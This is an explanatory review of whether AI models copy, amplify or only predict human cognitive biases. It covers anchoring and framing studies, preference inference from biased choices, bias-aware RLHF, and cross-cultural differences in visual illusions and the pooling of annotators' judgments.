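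Some of the missing variety can be recovered. Zhang and colleagues increased the variety of models' creative writing by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 by asking for several responses with their probabilities instead of a single response. Models may also learn to produce typical text without learning the raters' preference for it. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) reports that fine-tuning after pretraining makes a model's own writing more predictable but barely changes how much the model favors predictable writing when it judges texts.

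Ratings contain other biases that a model could copy. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) found a strong recency bias when people rated responses one after another, whether they read or heard them. But a flaw in a model trained on ratings doesn't have to come from the raters. In an example from *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), models trained to predict preferences chose a vague answer over the more specific one that human evaluators preferred.

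### Do models amplify human distortions?

In their July 2026 commentary, *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji argue that language models exaggerate human biases, that these biases grow with each generation of models, and that people who work with the models adopt them. They also argue that alignment training teaches models to give unbiased answers to direct questions, but that biased associations still influence the models' decisions.

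Copying alone would not explain amplification, because a network that matches human judgments perfectly has a bias of the same size as the human one, as in the example of the 12 cm line. The exponent in the typicality formula is one way training could exaggerate a tendency. Marin-Llobet and colleagues do not propose this mechanism, and their evidence comes from studies of finished models.

The claim that models exaggerate biases rests on five cited studies. Three concern social bias: judgments of people based on their dialect, judgments of character from faces, and demographic stereotypes in generated images. The study of generated images is about text-to-image systems, so it is not direct evidence about language models. A fourth study concerns cognitive dissonance in GPT-4o, and the fifth, by Cheung, Maier and Lieder, reports amplified biases in moral decisions. Lehr and Banaji co-wrote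 two of the five. These studies are a narrow basis for a general claim about reasoning, and none is mainly about anchoring or probability judgment.

The claim about successive generations has even less support outside social bias, because all five studies cited for it concern social judgments. Marin-Llobet and colleagues also cite Binz and Schulz's study of GPT-3 as evidence that models reproduce human reasoning errors. That study found several human-like errors, but GPT-3 is much older than current models, so the results cannot show whether the errors have grown since.

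Some of Marin-Llobet and colleagues' examples may not be inherited biases. They describe models' preference for their own writing as a "clear self-serving bias", but *Is the Judge Its Twin?* cites a finding by Wataoka and others that such models prefer text they can easily predict, whoever wrote it. Marin-Llobet and colleagues also point to biases toward invented social groups, which could not have come from existing prejudice against those groups. If models develop such biases independently, cleaner human data would not prevent them.

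Hiring experiments suggest that people adopt models' biases. Participants closely followed the racial preferences of a moderately biased system and resisted only when the bias was extreme. Such biased decisions could enter future training data, but the experiments do not show that each new model has become more biased as a result.

### Human-like errors and sensitivity to wording

Anchoring is the best candidate for a human-like error in recent models. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) tested seven models from four companies on questions from the Malberg benchmark. Every model's answers shifted toward a number included in the question. The average anchoring score was 0.163, or about 1.6 steps on an 11-option scale.

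Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, were no more resistant to the six biases tested than comparable models without reasoning. Their scores were on average 0.031 further from zero, a difference that could be due to chance. For Claude Haiku 4.5, average reasoning rose from 0 to 620 tokens without a reliable change in the size of its biases. If models anchored because they stopped adjusting too early, as resource-rational accounts suggest people do, more reasoning should have reduced anchoring. But the longest reasoning was only about 3,400 tokens, and the experiment had five questions per bias.

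Newer models may anchor less. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, asked for factual quantities after showing a number that supposedly came from a random generator. The number was either 1.5 times the true value or the true value divided by 1.5. The anchoring index is

$$\frac{\ln(\text{estimate}_{\text{high}}) - \ln(\text{estimate}_{\text{low}})}{\ln(\text{anchor}_{\text{high}}) - \ln(\text{anchor}_{\text{low}})}$$

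The anchoring score is 0 if the number has no effect on the estimates and 1 if they move in full proportion to it. The small model Qwen3-8B scored about 0.95, so its estimates were about 2.2 times as high after the high number as after the low one. The larger gpt-oss-120b scored 0.04, which means its estimates differed by about 3%. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 also had small scores. However, a model that can recall a fact does not need the anchor to estimate it, and GPT-6.1 Sol could recall so many of the answers that Jhang excluded it from the formal anchoring tests. Its low score may therefore reflect better recall rather than better judgment under uncertainty.

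Other biases disappeared or reversed. People who learn how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was. When Jhang told GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash an outcome and instructed them to set it aside, the models rated it slightly less likely than they did without knowing it. People also often neglect base rates. If 1% of people have a disease and a test detects 90% of cases but gives a false alarm for 10% of healthy people, a positive result means only an 8.3% chance of disease. The models solved such problems almost perfectly, but the numbers were laid out clearly, so this mostly tests arithmetic. In a small pilot that put similar problems into stories, GPT-4o mini was off by 11 percentage points on average and Qwen3-8B by 30.

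Studies conflict on whether language models show human-like framing effects. In Kraishan's experiment, all seven models shifted in the opposite direction from people, with an average score of −0.336. The models answered the same five questions, so the reversal may depend on those questions. In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), nearly all models overwhelmingly chose the positively worded option in a task about a 10% failure rate, as people tend to do. Both results show sensitivity to wording, but together they do not establish a consistent human-like framing effect. When the same benchmark offered four empty options, most models favored option C, a bias that depends only on the label and provides no evidence about human judgment.

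Famous puzzles are even weaker evidence. In the best-known test of the conjunction fallacy, people read about a woman and judge that she is more likely to have a certain job and belong to an activist group than to have the job. This is impossible, because anyone who fits the first description also fits the second. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) gave a version of this puzzle to Jev, an AI decision model. Jev answered the original wording correctly all 500 times and an edited version incorrectly all 500 times. Jev may have learned the answer to the original puzzle, so its success there does not show that it applies the rule. The error on the edited version resembles the human one, but one reworded puzzle cannot show that Jev reasons as people do.

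Tests with many different items are more informative. Jhang, Imannezhad and others found that GPT-5 broke the conjunction rule in 18.8% of its judgments, compared with 58.5% for people, so it did not amplify the human error. In *OptimismBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini Flash 3 made no conjunction errors on the English items. But on a test of whether probabilities change in only one direction as a dose increases, the same models put 29 to 33% of the pairs in the wrong order. These answers are inconsistent as probabilities, but without human answers to the same questions, there is no evidence that the errors are human-like.

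## Predicting a human bias without sharing it

A network could predict people's biased answers and still give unbiased answers of its own, just as a tutor can know which mistakes students tend to make and correct them without making the same mistakes. The face models of Peterson and colleagues predict how trustworthy a stranger looks to people. That prediction becomes an error only if someone treats it as a measure of the stranger's character.

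### Two questions about one line

The 10 cm line with arrowheads looks 12 cm long to people. A network might represent "people see this line as 12 cm" or "this line is 12 cm". If it outputs a single number that matches people's answers, we can't tell which one it represents.

Suppose a line is 10 units long, but an illusion leads most people to say 12. To test a network's behavior, researchers could ask it how long most people would say the line is and what length a ruler would show. A network that models the illusion without sharing it answers 12 and then 10. A network that shares the illusion answers 12 both times, and one that neither shares nor models it answers 10 both times.

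A language model might pass this test by repeating text about the figure from its training data. The test should therefore use unfamiliar figures and add a task that depends on length, such as having a robot cut a strip of tape to cover the line. If the network correctly gives the length as 10 cm but has the robot cut 12 cm of tape, the illusion still affects its behavior.

An internal test would check whether the network's activations encode both the line's measured length and the length people report. Researchers would fit a separate linear decoder, a weighted sum of the activations, to each length. The pictures would have to vary the arrowheads and the measured length independently, because otherwise a decoder fitted to one length could also predict the other.

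Even if both decoders work, the network may not use both lengths. If it encodes the measured length and the type of arrowhead, a decoder can calculate the perceived length from these even if the network never does. Researchers would also have to change the activations so that one decoder's output changes and the other's stays the same, then see whether the robot cuts a different strip. If only changes to the measured length affect the strip, the robot is using that length to make the cut.

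### What the training data would have to contain

Training a network only on people's answers doesn't require it to represent a line's true length separately from the length people report. If people judge a 10 cm line with arrowheads to be 12 cm long, one network could compute the true length and add 2 cm for the arrowheads, while another could encode only the 12 cm. Both answer 12 cm, so they have the same loss, and only the inductive bias favors one over the other. Even the first network hasn't learned to give 10 cm as an answer.

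Adding measured lengths to the training data would change this, provided the network is told which question to answer. For a line *x* with a reported length *y* and a measured length *t*, the loss would be

$$(f(x, \text{people}) - y)^2 + (f(x, \text{ruler}) - t)^2$$

If *y* is 12 and *t* is 10, a network that gives the same answer to both questions does best with 11, which has a loss of 2. A network that answers 12 and 10 has a loss of zero. The measurements have to include lines with arrowheads, because the two answers agree on plain lines. A network could fit measurements of plain lines and still report 12 cm for the line with arrowheads. Feedback from actions, such as whether the tape covered the line, could serve the same purpose as a ruler.

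### Inferring goals from biased choices

No ruler measures what a person wants. A system meant to serve people's goals often has to infer them from choices, and the choices may be biased. Inverse reinforcement learning does this by looking for a reward function, a numerical score for outcomes, that would explain what a person does. It commonly assumes that people follow the Boltzmann model, in which the probability of choosing option *a* is

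$$P(a) = \frac{e^{\beta r(a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta r(b)}}$$

Here *r* is the reward and β is the rationality parameter, which sets how reliably the person picks the better option. Suppose a vegetarian café has a reward of 2 for someone and a donut shop has a reward of 1. With β = 0 the person chooses at random, with β = 1 they pick the café 73% of the time, and with β = 3 they pick it 95% of the time.

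The model allows for random mistakes but not systematic ones, because with any positive β the better option is always the more likely choice. If this person gives in to temptation and buys donuts two times out of three, the model with β = 1 assigns donuts a value 0.69 (ln 2) higher than the café. Watching the person for longer only increases the certainty of this wrong estimate, just as asking more people doesn't correct the estimate of the line's length.

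Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built biases into the model of the person, including hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of a reward *d* days away by 1 + *kd*. With *k* = 1, a person values $100 today more than $110 tomorrow (100 compared with 55), but values $110 in 31 days slightly more than $100 in 30 days (3.44 compared with 3.23). They may therefore plan to wait for the larger reward and then change their mind.

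Evans and colleagues distinguish two kinds of planner. A naive planner sets out for the café by the shortest route, passes the donut shop and gives in. A sophisticated planner foresees the temptation and takes a longer route to avoid it. Their program tests many combinations of preferences, beliefs, discounting and noise, and calculates how probable each one is given the person's route.

In one example, someone ended up at a donut shop on two trips and took the long way to the café on a third. The program put the probability that this person preferred the café at 0.59, whereas a model without the bias inferred a preference for donuts. Of 50 people who saw the same trips, 54% thought the person preferred the café, which is too close to half to be strong evidence for the program. But in another experiment, people rated giving in to temptation or avoiding it as the best explanation for such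 routes.

Evans and colleagues also mention someone who smokes every day but wants to quit. A model could predict every cigarette this person smokes and still be wrong about what they value.

### Behavior alone cannot separate goals from biases

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, that no amount of data on a person's behavior is enough to reveal both their goals and their biases. They describe a person by a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, which turns the reward function into behavior and includes all the person's biases. The behavior π is what the person does in every possible situation, so *p*(*R*) = π. For every reward function, some planner produces exactly this behavior, for example one that ignores the reward function and always outputs π. So an observer who could predict everything a person does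 still could not rule out any goal.

The same is true of the line if we have only people's answers. An answer of 12 cm could come from a 10 cm line and an illusion that adds 2 cm, a 12 cm line and no illusion, or a 14 cm line and an illusion that subtracts 2 cm.

Scientists often choose between explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation, and show that this doesn't help. Three absurd explanations are about as simple as any that fit:

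- The person wants nothing and acts this way regardless.
- The person wants only to do exactly what they do at each moment, and is perfectly rational.
- The person wants to avoid doing what they do, and always makes the worst choice.

Each explanation is little longer than a description of the behavior, which any correct explanation has to reproduce anyway. Reversing both the goals and the planner also gives an explanation of similar length. In the Boltzmann model, for instance, changing the signs of β and all the rewards leaves every probability the same. A system that adopted the reversed explanation would work against everything the person wants.

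Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation we would consider reasonable is more complex than the absurd ones. One reason they give is that a full account of anchoring would have to explain how its strength varies from case to case, including why it seems to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

They conclude that inferring goals requires normative assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as reasonable behavior, and that observation alone cannot supply these assumptions. People must already share some of them, since they often agree about when someone is acting irrationally.

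With suitable assumptions, an observer can learn a lot about people's preferences from their imperfect choices. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) shows that an observer can identify the exact preferences of imperfect decision makers in a narrower setting, where preferences consist of a trade-off between two kinds of mistakes. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, give an example in which a bias helps the observer. Two rewards lie near a dangerous hole. A rational person stays away whichever reward is larger, so the observer can't tell from their path which one they prefer. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger one, but the observer has to know that the person is an optimist to infer the preference from that choice.

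### Learning the biases

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tested whether a neural network could learn the planner from data. The study simulated demonstrators moving around 14 × 14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some demonstrators were optimal, while others discounted hyperbolically, looked only a few steps ahead, or misjudged the risk of slipping. Each type also had a noisy version.

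The researchers tried two ways around the impossibility result. One method first learned the planner from tasks with known rewards. The other started with a planner trained to imitate an optimal agent, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together. In the table, "reward" is what a system would earn by pursuing the inferred goals, as a percentage of the maximum. "Actions predicted" is the accuracy on new grids with the same rewards but different walls.

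| Method | Reward, average of all demonstrators | Reward, optimal demonstrator | Actions predicted, optimal demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume the demonstrator is optimal | 67.0% | 87.3% | 61.3% |
| Assume Boltzmann noise | 79.7% | 73.9% | 59.8% |
| Learn the planner from known rewards | 89.5% | 86.9% | 62.0% |
| Learn both, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% | 88.5% | 63.6% |
| Learn both from scratch | 2.6% | 2.6% | 72.4% |

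The last method predicted the demonstrator's actions best but earned almost no reward. It had found a planner and rewards that together fitted the behavior, but the rewards were wrong. A system can therefore predict people accurately without inferring their goals correctly.

Learning the planner worked better on average than assuming either optimality or Boltzmann noise, but the neural planner was imprecise. Replacing it with an exact planning algorithm raised the reward for the optimal demonstrator to 98.1%. The exact algorithm did badly when its assumptions were wrong, getting only 8.7% with a demonstrator that had Boltzmann noise. Shah and colleagues recommend combining learning with what we already know about human biases. They tested only simulated demonstrators, each with the same bias on every grid, whereas real people's biases probably vary from task to task.

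### Models built to predict people

Centaur is a language model built to predict what people do in psychology experiments (*Centaur*, 2024; peer-reviewed version, *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, 2025). Binz, Akata and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, a collection of transcripts from 160 experiments with about 60,000 participants and 10.7 million choices. They computed the loss only on the words that recorded participants' choices, so Centaur learned to reproduce those choices, including the errors.

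Centaur's average loss was 0.44 on participants who were not in its training data, compared with 0.58 for Llama and 0.56 for psychologists' specialized models. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 64%, 56% and 57% for the choices people actually made. Centaur also predicted people better than Llama did in experiments that differed from its training data, including a test of logical reasoning and a gambling task with three options instead of two.

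Centaur can both predict and reproduce a human limitation. In one study of economic games, participants guessed a person's moves better than an artificial agent's. When Centaur took the participants' place, it correctly guessed 64% of the person's moves and 35% of the agent's. It did as well as Llama on standard tests of ability, so learning human errors did not make it less capable overall. But those tests used different questions. To show that Centaur can model a bias without sharing it, researchers would have to ask it for both the typical human answer and the correct answer to the same problem.

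*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) raises theoretical objections to treating Centaur as a candidate for a unified theory of cognition. Other critics suspect that Centaur relies on patterns in people's earlier choices. For example, someone who always presses the left button is easy to predict without knowing anything about the task. Xie and Zhu, and Liu and Ding, reported that Centaur kept much of its accuracy when they removed the instructions or left only the earlier choices.

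Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, examined this suspicion with models of their own. They fine-tuned 14 smaller models on Psych-101 and removed parts of the transcripts from 27 experiments, using eight of the models. They measured how much of the models' advantage over guessing remained:

$$R = \frac{\ln k - \text{loss after removal}}{\ln k - \text{original loss}}$$

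Guessing among *k* options gives a loss of ln *k*, so *R* is 1 if the model's loss is zero, 0 if the model does no better than guessing, and negative if it does worse. Without the instructions, *R* was 0.84. When the researchers also replaced the details of what participants saw and the feedback they got with vague phrases such as "a shape", *R* fell to −0.12. When the model was given only the earlier choices, *R* was −0.26.

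The models therefore relied heavily on the content of the experiments. But the altered transcripts looked unlike anything in the training data, which may have made the drop larger. A model can also use everything a participant saw without representing the correct answer separately from the answer people give.

A model with 0.6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) matched the researchers' reproduction of the 70-billion-parameter Centaur on new participants, provided fine-tuning could change enough of its behavior. Size mattered much more on new experiments, where only three of the 14 models did better than the best model without fine-tuning. Oh and Gobet recommend such models for estimating noise ceilings, and only for the kinds of experiment in the training data, but do not regard them as theories of cognition.

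Language models without this training can misjudge people in the opposite direction, by expecting them to be more rational than they are. Suppose someone can have $45 for certain or a 50% chance of $100. The gamble has the higher expected value, $50, but a cautious person may take the $45. *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compared the predictions of models such as GPT-4o with a large dataset of human decisions. The predicted choices were closer to maximizing expected value than people's actual choices.

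People also tend to assume that others choose rationally, and the models shared this bias. The conclusions that models and people drew from someone else's decisions were highly correlated. According to Liu and colleagues, the models' picture of human decisions matches what people expect of one another rather than how they behave. A system with this bias might see a person take the $45 and draw the wrong conclusion about what they want.

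Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave language models economic and financial problems that psychologists and economists had designed to reveal human biases, and found that instructing the models to decide rationally made them less biased. This suggests that the models could work out better answers than their default ones. To pass the behavioral test, they would also have to predict the biased human answers correctly.

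### Giving biased feedback less weight

Preference training for language models usually relies on the Boltzmann model too. If the two options are answers with rewards *r*₁ and *r*₂, the probability that a rater prefers the first is

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

Developers normally use the same β for every comparison. In May 2026, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, proposed lowering it when a rater's choice looks biased. A second language model, the judge, estimates the probability *D* that a bias influenced the choice, and the method sets

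$$\beta = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(\theta - D)}}$$

where θ is the estimate at which β is one half and *k* sets how abruptly it changes. On their larger dataset, the researchers used θ = 0.4 and *k* = 30. An estimate of 0.3 then gives a β of 0.953, and an estimate of 0.5 gives 0.047.

Suppose three raters prefer the biased answer to a question and one prefers the correct answer. If the two answers start with equal rewards, each comparison raises the reward of the preferred answer relative to the other, with a strength proportional to that comparison's β. If all four comparisons have the same β, the biased answer wins by three to one, whatever the value of β. If the three biased choices each have a β of 0.047 and the correct one has a β of 0.953, the correct answer wins by 0.953 to 0.141.

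The researchers tested this on a dataset covering 29 biases, with two possible answers to each question. The model trained with a varying β chose the correct answer 67.6% of the time, up from 42.4% before fine-tuning. Versions trained with a fixed or random β scored about 1.8%. Guessing would give 50%, so most of the gap between the methods comes from the fixed and random versions scoring far below chance. On a second dataset, with only 21 test questions, the varying-β method scored 49.2%, which was not reliably better than the model before fine-tuning.

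The researchers generated the biased feedback themselves, without raters. For every question, three preferences favored the biased answer and one favored the correct answer. A model that learns from such data with a fixed β is trained to favor the biased answer every time, which explains the 1.8%. Real raters would be right about many questions and wrong about others. When the researchers used equal numbers of biased and correct preferences, the fixed β gave 47.9% and the varying β gave 82.7%.

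The method also needed some correct answers. For each bias, the researchers checked the judge against 20 labeled examples and reversed its estimates where they tended to be backwards. They also chose θ and *k* using validation data with known answers. After these corrections, the judge identified the more biased of two answers 82.2% of the time. The trained model improved mainly where the judge could already recognize the bias. The varying β raised the score by more than 80 percentage points over the fixed one for the 21 biases where the judge's accuracy was above 85%, but by at most one point for the four where the judge was close to guessing.

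The judge provides the kind of normative assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann say is necessary, because it decides which choices do not reflect what people really want. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that this risks paternalism, but say they reinterpret choices only where psychologists have shown that people tend to be less rational. This defense is strongest for errors of logic, such as the conjunction fallacy, and weaker for the person who takes the $45, who may be making a mistake or may just dislike risk.

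## Differences between people and cultures in perception

A human-aligned model is aligned with the particular people whose judgments went into its training. Who they were would matter little if everyone perceived the world alike, but Muttenthaler and colleagues describe whether people do as a central, unsettled question of cognitive science in their survey. If perception varies between cultures, a network could copy the habits of one population while its designers mistake them for universal human traits. The average of many people's judgments may also fail to match how any individual perceives the world if perception varies mostly from person to person.

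### The Müller-Lyer illusion

The best-known evidence for cultural differences comes from Segall, Campbell and Herskovits (1966), who tested nearly 2,000 people from 16 cultures on the Müller-Lyer illusion. They showed each person 12 drawings in which the two lines differed in length by varying amounts, and asked which line was longer. A person's score was the number of answers that agreed with the illusion. American college students scored high, while some groups, such as San hunter-gatherers in southern Africa, hardly seemed to see the illusion at all. *Is visual perception WEIRD?* (Amir and Firestone, 2025) describes and disputes this evidence.

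The team also recorded each group's surroundings and found stronger illusions where there were more rectangular buildings. The psychologist Richard Gregory proposed that people see the lines as corners. Fins that spread outward from the ends of a line make it look like the far corner of a room, while fins that fold back along it make it look like the near corner of a building. The visual system enlarges whatever seems farther away, so the line with outward fins looks longer. On his account, people who grow up without such corners never learn to make the error.

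Henrich and colleagues used the illusion as their leading example in a 2010 paper arguing that psychologists rely too much on people from Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies. If even the apparent length of a line depends on where someone grew up, results from American students, or from a network trained on their judgments, may not hold for people who grew up elsewhere.

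Amir and Firestone argue that culture almost certainly does not create the Müller-Lyer illusion. Guppies trained to swim to the longer of two lines for food chose the line that looks longer to people, even though the two were equal. Pigeons, horses and lizards also show the illusion. It occurs with figures that have no straight lines and in senses other than sight. People born blind experience it after surgery gives them sight. The statistics of natural scenes can also explain it, even without buildings. A network could learn the same statistics from photographs, so it is plausible that networks and people would converge on the illusion.

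One objection is that captive animals also live among corners; the horses, for example, grew up in a barn. Amir and Firestone reply that this can hardly explain the results for flies, which do not encounter carpentry at a scale that would teach them the illusion.

These findings are strong evidence against the claim that people need carpentered surroundings to see the illusion. They are weaker evidence on whether surroundings affect its strength, because we cannot learn from a guppy's choices how San hunters compare with students in Illinois. On that question, Amir and Firestone rely more on inconsistencies in the historical data. In 1905, W. H. R. Rivers reported that the Urális and Sholagas, who lived in the jungles of India, saw a stronger illusion than English people did, which is the opposite of what the carpentry explanation predicts.

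More recent data support a difference in strength. *Visual attention in 5-year-olds from three different cultures* tested children on the Müller-Lyer illusion, two versions of the Ebbinghaus illusion, and the Sander illusion, in which the diagonals of two parallelograms look unequal. The average error was 20.1% for urban German children, 17.7% for urban Japanese children and 13.9% for children from rural Cameroon. So the Cameroonian children saw the illusions, but about 30% less strongly than the German children. A network that copied the German children's errors would show illusions that all three groups see, but they would be too strong to match the Japanese or Cameroonian children.

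### Rectangles or circles

The Coffer illusion is a pattern of shaded lines in which people can see either rectangular panels, like those of a paneled door, or circles. *Beyond Muller-Lyer* (Kroupin, Davis and colleagues, 2025) compared three groups on this and other figures: people in the United States and United Kingdom, residents of a Namibian town, and rural Namibian villagers. The villagers were Himba, whose traditional homes are mostly round huts. After participants said what they saw, the researchers asked whether they could see any other shapes. The table gives the results as reported in blue News' *What you see reveals where you come from* (2025), which does not give group sizes.

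| Shapes people reported | US and UK | Namibian town | Himba villages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only rectangles | 81% | Not given | Under 2% |
| Rectangles first, then circles | About 17% | 13% | Under 3% |
| Circles first, then rectangles | 3% | 67% | 48% |
| Only circles | 0% | 19% | 48% |

The villages and the Western sample differ greatly, but neither group is making a mistake, because the picture contains both rectangles and circles. A preference for rectangles is a bias only if someone has a reason to want circles. The results show which of two correct interpretations comes to mind first, whereas the Müller-Lyer illusion involves an error about length.

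The cause of the difference is also uncertain. The villages differ from London or New York in schooling, language and exposure to pictures as well as in architecture. The town sample helps only a little, because people in the town probably also have more schooling and see more pictures than villagers do. In that sample, 86% still saw circles first or saw only circles, much closer to the villagers than to the Western sample. If rectangular surroundings cause the difference, living in this town did not remove most of it. The results had not been peer reviewed when blue News reported them in June 2025.

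Kroupin and colleagues present their findings as a reply to Amir and Firestone. They report further differences in the Café Wall illusion, where offset tiles make parallel lines look tilted, and in how people perceive partly hidden shapes. A later preprint, *Visual illusions reveal wide range of cross-cultural differences in visual perception*, adds that rural Namibians often failed to see things that were obvious to British and American participants, and vice versa. Both sides could be right. The Müller-Lyer illusion may have an ancient origin that most animals share, while experience strongly affects how people interpret an ambiguous pattern.

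The Coffer results also matter for networks not trained on human judgments. *Major urban-rural differences in perception of a visual illusion*, the preprint on the Coffer figure, warns that machine training datasets come largely from carpentered environments. A network trained on photographs of cities might favor rectangles for the same reason Londoners do, and a researcher who compared it only with Londoners would conclude that it sees the way people in general do.

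### Perception, words, attention and pictures

Two groups can give different answers about a picture even when it looks the same to both. They may use words differently, pay attention to different parts, or have different amounts of practice with pictures. One Himba participant who saw circles in the Coffer figure said she saw "houses". Someone who recorded only her word might have counted it as a report of rectangles.

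The Ebbinghaus illusion is weaker for Himba than for English people. Researchers tested whether this is because the Himba language has no words for geometric shapes such as circles. The illusion usually weakens when diamonds, rather than other circles, surround the central circle. If this depended on having different names for the shapes, the change should affect the Himba less. It weakened the illusion equally in both groups, which counts against the naming explanation. The researchers instead suggested that the Himba attend more to local details and therefore less to the surrounding shapes.

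Living in a town seems to make Himba people more sensitive to the Ebbinghaus illusion. According to a report in The Psychologist, Himba who had lived for several years in Opuwo, a town in their region, were as sensitive to it as British people. Villagers who had visited the town up to three times were no more sensitive than those who had never been there. People who move to a town may differ from those who stay in villages, but the difference also appears in children. *Effects of Culture and the Urban Environment*, with 336 participants, found a stronger illusion in children in the town than in those in the villages. British children showed a robust illusion from the age of 7 or 8, while children in remote villages showed none until 9 or 10.

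The British and Japanese participants also chose by overall shape more often when they judged similarity. In a typical test, people see a large square made of small crosses and choose whether a square made of circles or a triangle made of crosses is more like it. The odd-one-out task is similar, so differences in attention can directly affect a network's training data, even if everyone sees all the shapes equally well. Instructions can also shift attention, so designers have some control over these differences.

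Practice with pictures is another possible explanation. Goldsmiths' *Urban living and access to schooling shapes how kids perceive size*, a university announcement about research on the Ebbinghaus illusion in children, proposes that schooling changes how people look at pictures. *Cultural Differences in Perceptual Reorganization in US and Pirahã Adults* (Yoon, Witthoft and colleagues, 2014) studied photographs reduced to patches of pure black and white. American adults can usually make out what such an image shows once they have seen the original photograph. Seeing the original did little to help adults of the Pirahã, a hunter-gatherer people with limited exposure to modern visual media.

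However, learning to read does not seem to explain these differences. *Do illiterates have illusions?* compared 161 people in Chennai, India, from illiterate to highly literate, and found no effect of literacy on whether they saw illusions of shape and color. The comparison tests the effect of schooling better than the effect of familiarity with pictures, since even people who cannot read presumably see many pictures in a large city.

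Better methods can rule out some of these explanations. Rivers had people adjust one line on a sliding device until it looked as long as the other, so they did not need to describe anything. In the study of five-year-olds, the children first adjusted the same shapes without the misleading surroundings, which measured how accurately they could do the task itself. A test with solid objects would also remove the need to interpret a picture. For a network that sorts photographs, though, familiarity with photographs may be part of what its designers want it to learn.

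### How much do individuals differ?

People from the same culture also differ in how strongly an illusion affects them. These differences are stable if people give much the same answers on another day, and otherwise they are noise. Even a stable difference in one illusion does not predict much about others. *Closely matched comparisons suggest that separable processes mediate contextual size illusions* (2025) notes that several earlier studies found no compelling association between the strengths of different illusions, including the Ebbinghaus, Ponzo and tilt illusions. So a single number for "susceptibility to illusions" would not be enough to adapt a network to a particular person.

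Individual differences are especially large in impressions of faces. *Face evaluation* (Todorov, Oh and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies in which people judged the same faces more than once. The repetition lets researchers set aside inconsistent answers and divide the remaining variance into a part that depends on the face and a part that depends on the judge. For trustworthiness, the faces accounted for less than 10%. The rest depended on the judge, because some people trust faces more in general and people differ in which faces they trust more. The part that depends on the face was larger only for simpler judgments, such as age and masculinity.

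Yet average ratings of trustworthiness are very consistent. In data from 11 world regions, the averages for any two regions had a correlation between 0.71 and 0.96. These findings are compatible because averaging removes personal differences, whether or not they are stable. Let *s* be the shared fraction of the variance, and suppose for simplicity that the rest consists of personal preferences for particular faces. If two separate groups of *n* people rate the same faces, the expected correlation between their averages is

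$$r_n = \frac{s}{s + (1-s)/n}$$

With *s* = 0.1, two individuals' ratings correlate at only 0.1, while the average ratings of two groups correlate at 0.77 for groups of 30 and 0.92 for groups of 100. Even a face model like that of Peterson and colleagues would therefore account for only a tenth of the variance in one rater's impressions if it predicted the averages perfectly.

Todorov and colleagues warn that models of average judgments therefore give a misleading picture of such impressions. They describe how models fitted to one person predicted that person's judgments of new faces better than models fitted to other people did. For masculinity, it made no difference whose judgments the model was fitted to, so pooling people's judgments was harmless.

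### What pooling does to a similarity space

Suppose a third of annotators sort objects by color, a third by shape and a third by use. They see a red apple, a red boomerang, a banana and a yellow tennis ball. Each pair of objects has exactly one of these properties in common. The apple and the boomerang are both red, the boomerang and the banana are both curved, and the apple and the banana are both food. The tennis ball is yellow like the banana, round like the apple and made for throwing like the boomerang. The table shows the probability that an annotator judges each pair the most similar in the triplet of apple, boomerang and banana.

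| Pair | Color sorters | Shape sorters | Use sorters | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple and boomerang | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Boomerang and banana | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Apple and banana | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |

The other three triplets give the same pooled probabilities. To match them, a network has to make all six pairs equally similar, even though every annotator sees two pairs of matching objects. The result would be the same if the annotators were less consistent, for instance if they chose their preferred pair 80% of the time and each of the other two 10% of the time.

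The soft labels look as if everyone had been guessing. The noise ceiling for these triplets is 33%, even though each annotator might repeat their own answers tomorrow. A network could also fit the pooled data by giving all four objects the same vector, which would lose all the information about color, shape and use.

Pooling judgments works better when objects share more than one property. If a red ball replaces the boomerang, it matches the apple in both color and shape, so two thirds of the annotators pair the ball with the apple. The pooled space then ranks pairs by how many properties they share. No annotator used this rule, but it may be a reasonable compromise for a network with many purposes.

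The compromise depends on the mix of annotators. If half of them sort by color, 30% by shape and 20% by use, the pooled probabilities for the first triplet are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A network that always picks the most probable pair will then sort these four objects by color. Similarly, an equal mix of Western and Himba viewers would give the Coffer figure a soft label of about 50% rectangles and 50% circles, although viewers within each group nearly all agree on which shape they see first.

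### Choosing among human references

Pooling is the easiest option because researchers can recruit anyone and don't have to record who gave which answer. It is also the right choice when people differ only by noise. Otherwise, it favors the most common group in the sample. The psychologist Michael Muthukrishna, one of the researchers on the Himba study, says in blue News that "you should have some people in the room who see circles". But if their answers go into the same average, the network may still learn a space that fits neither group. Choosing experts instead of lay judges changes who is in the sample, but experts can disagree too.

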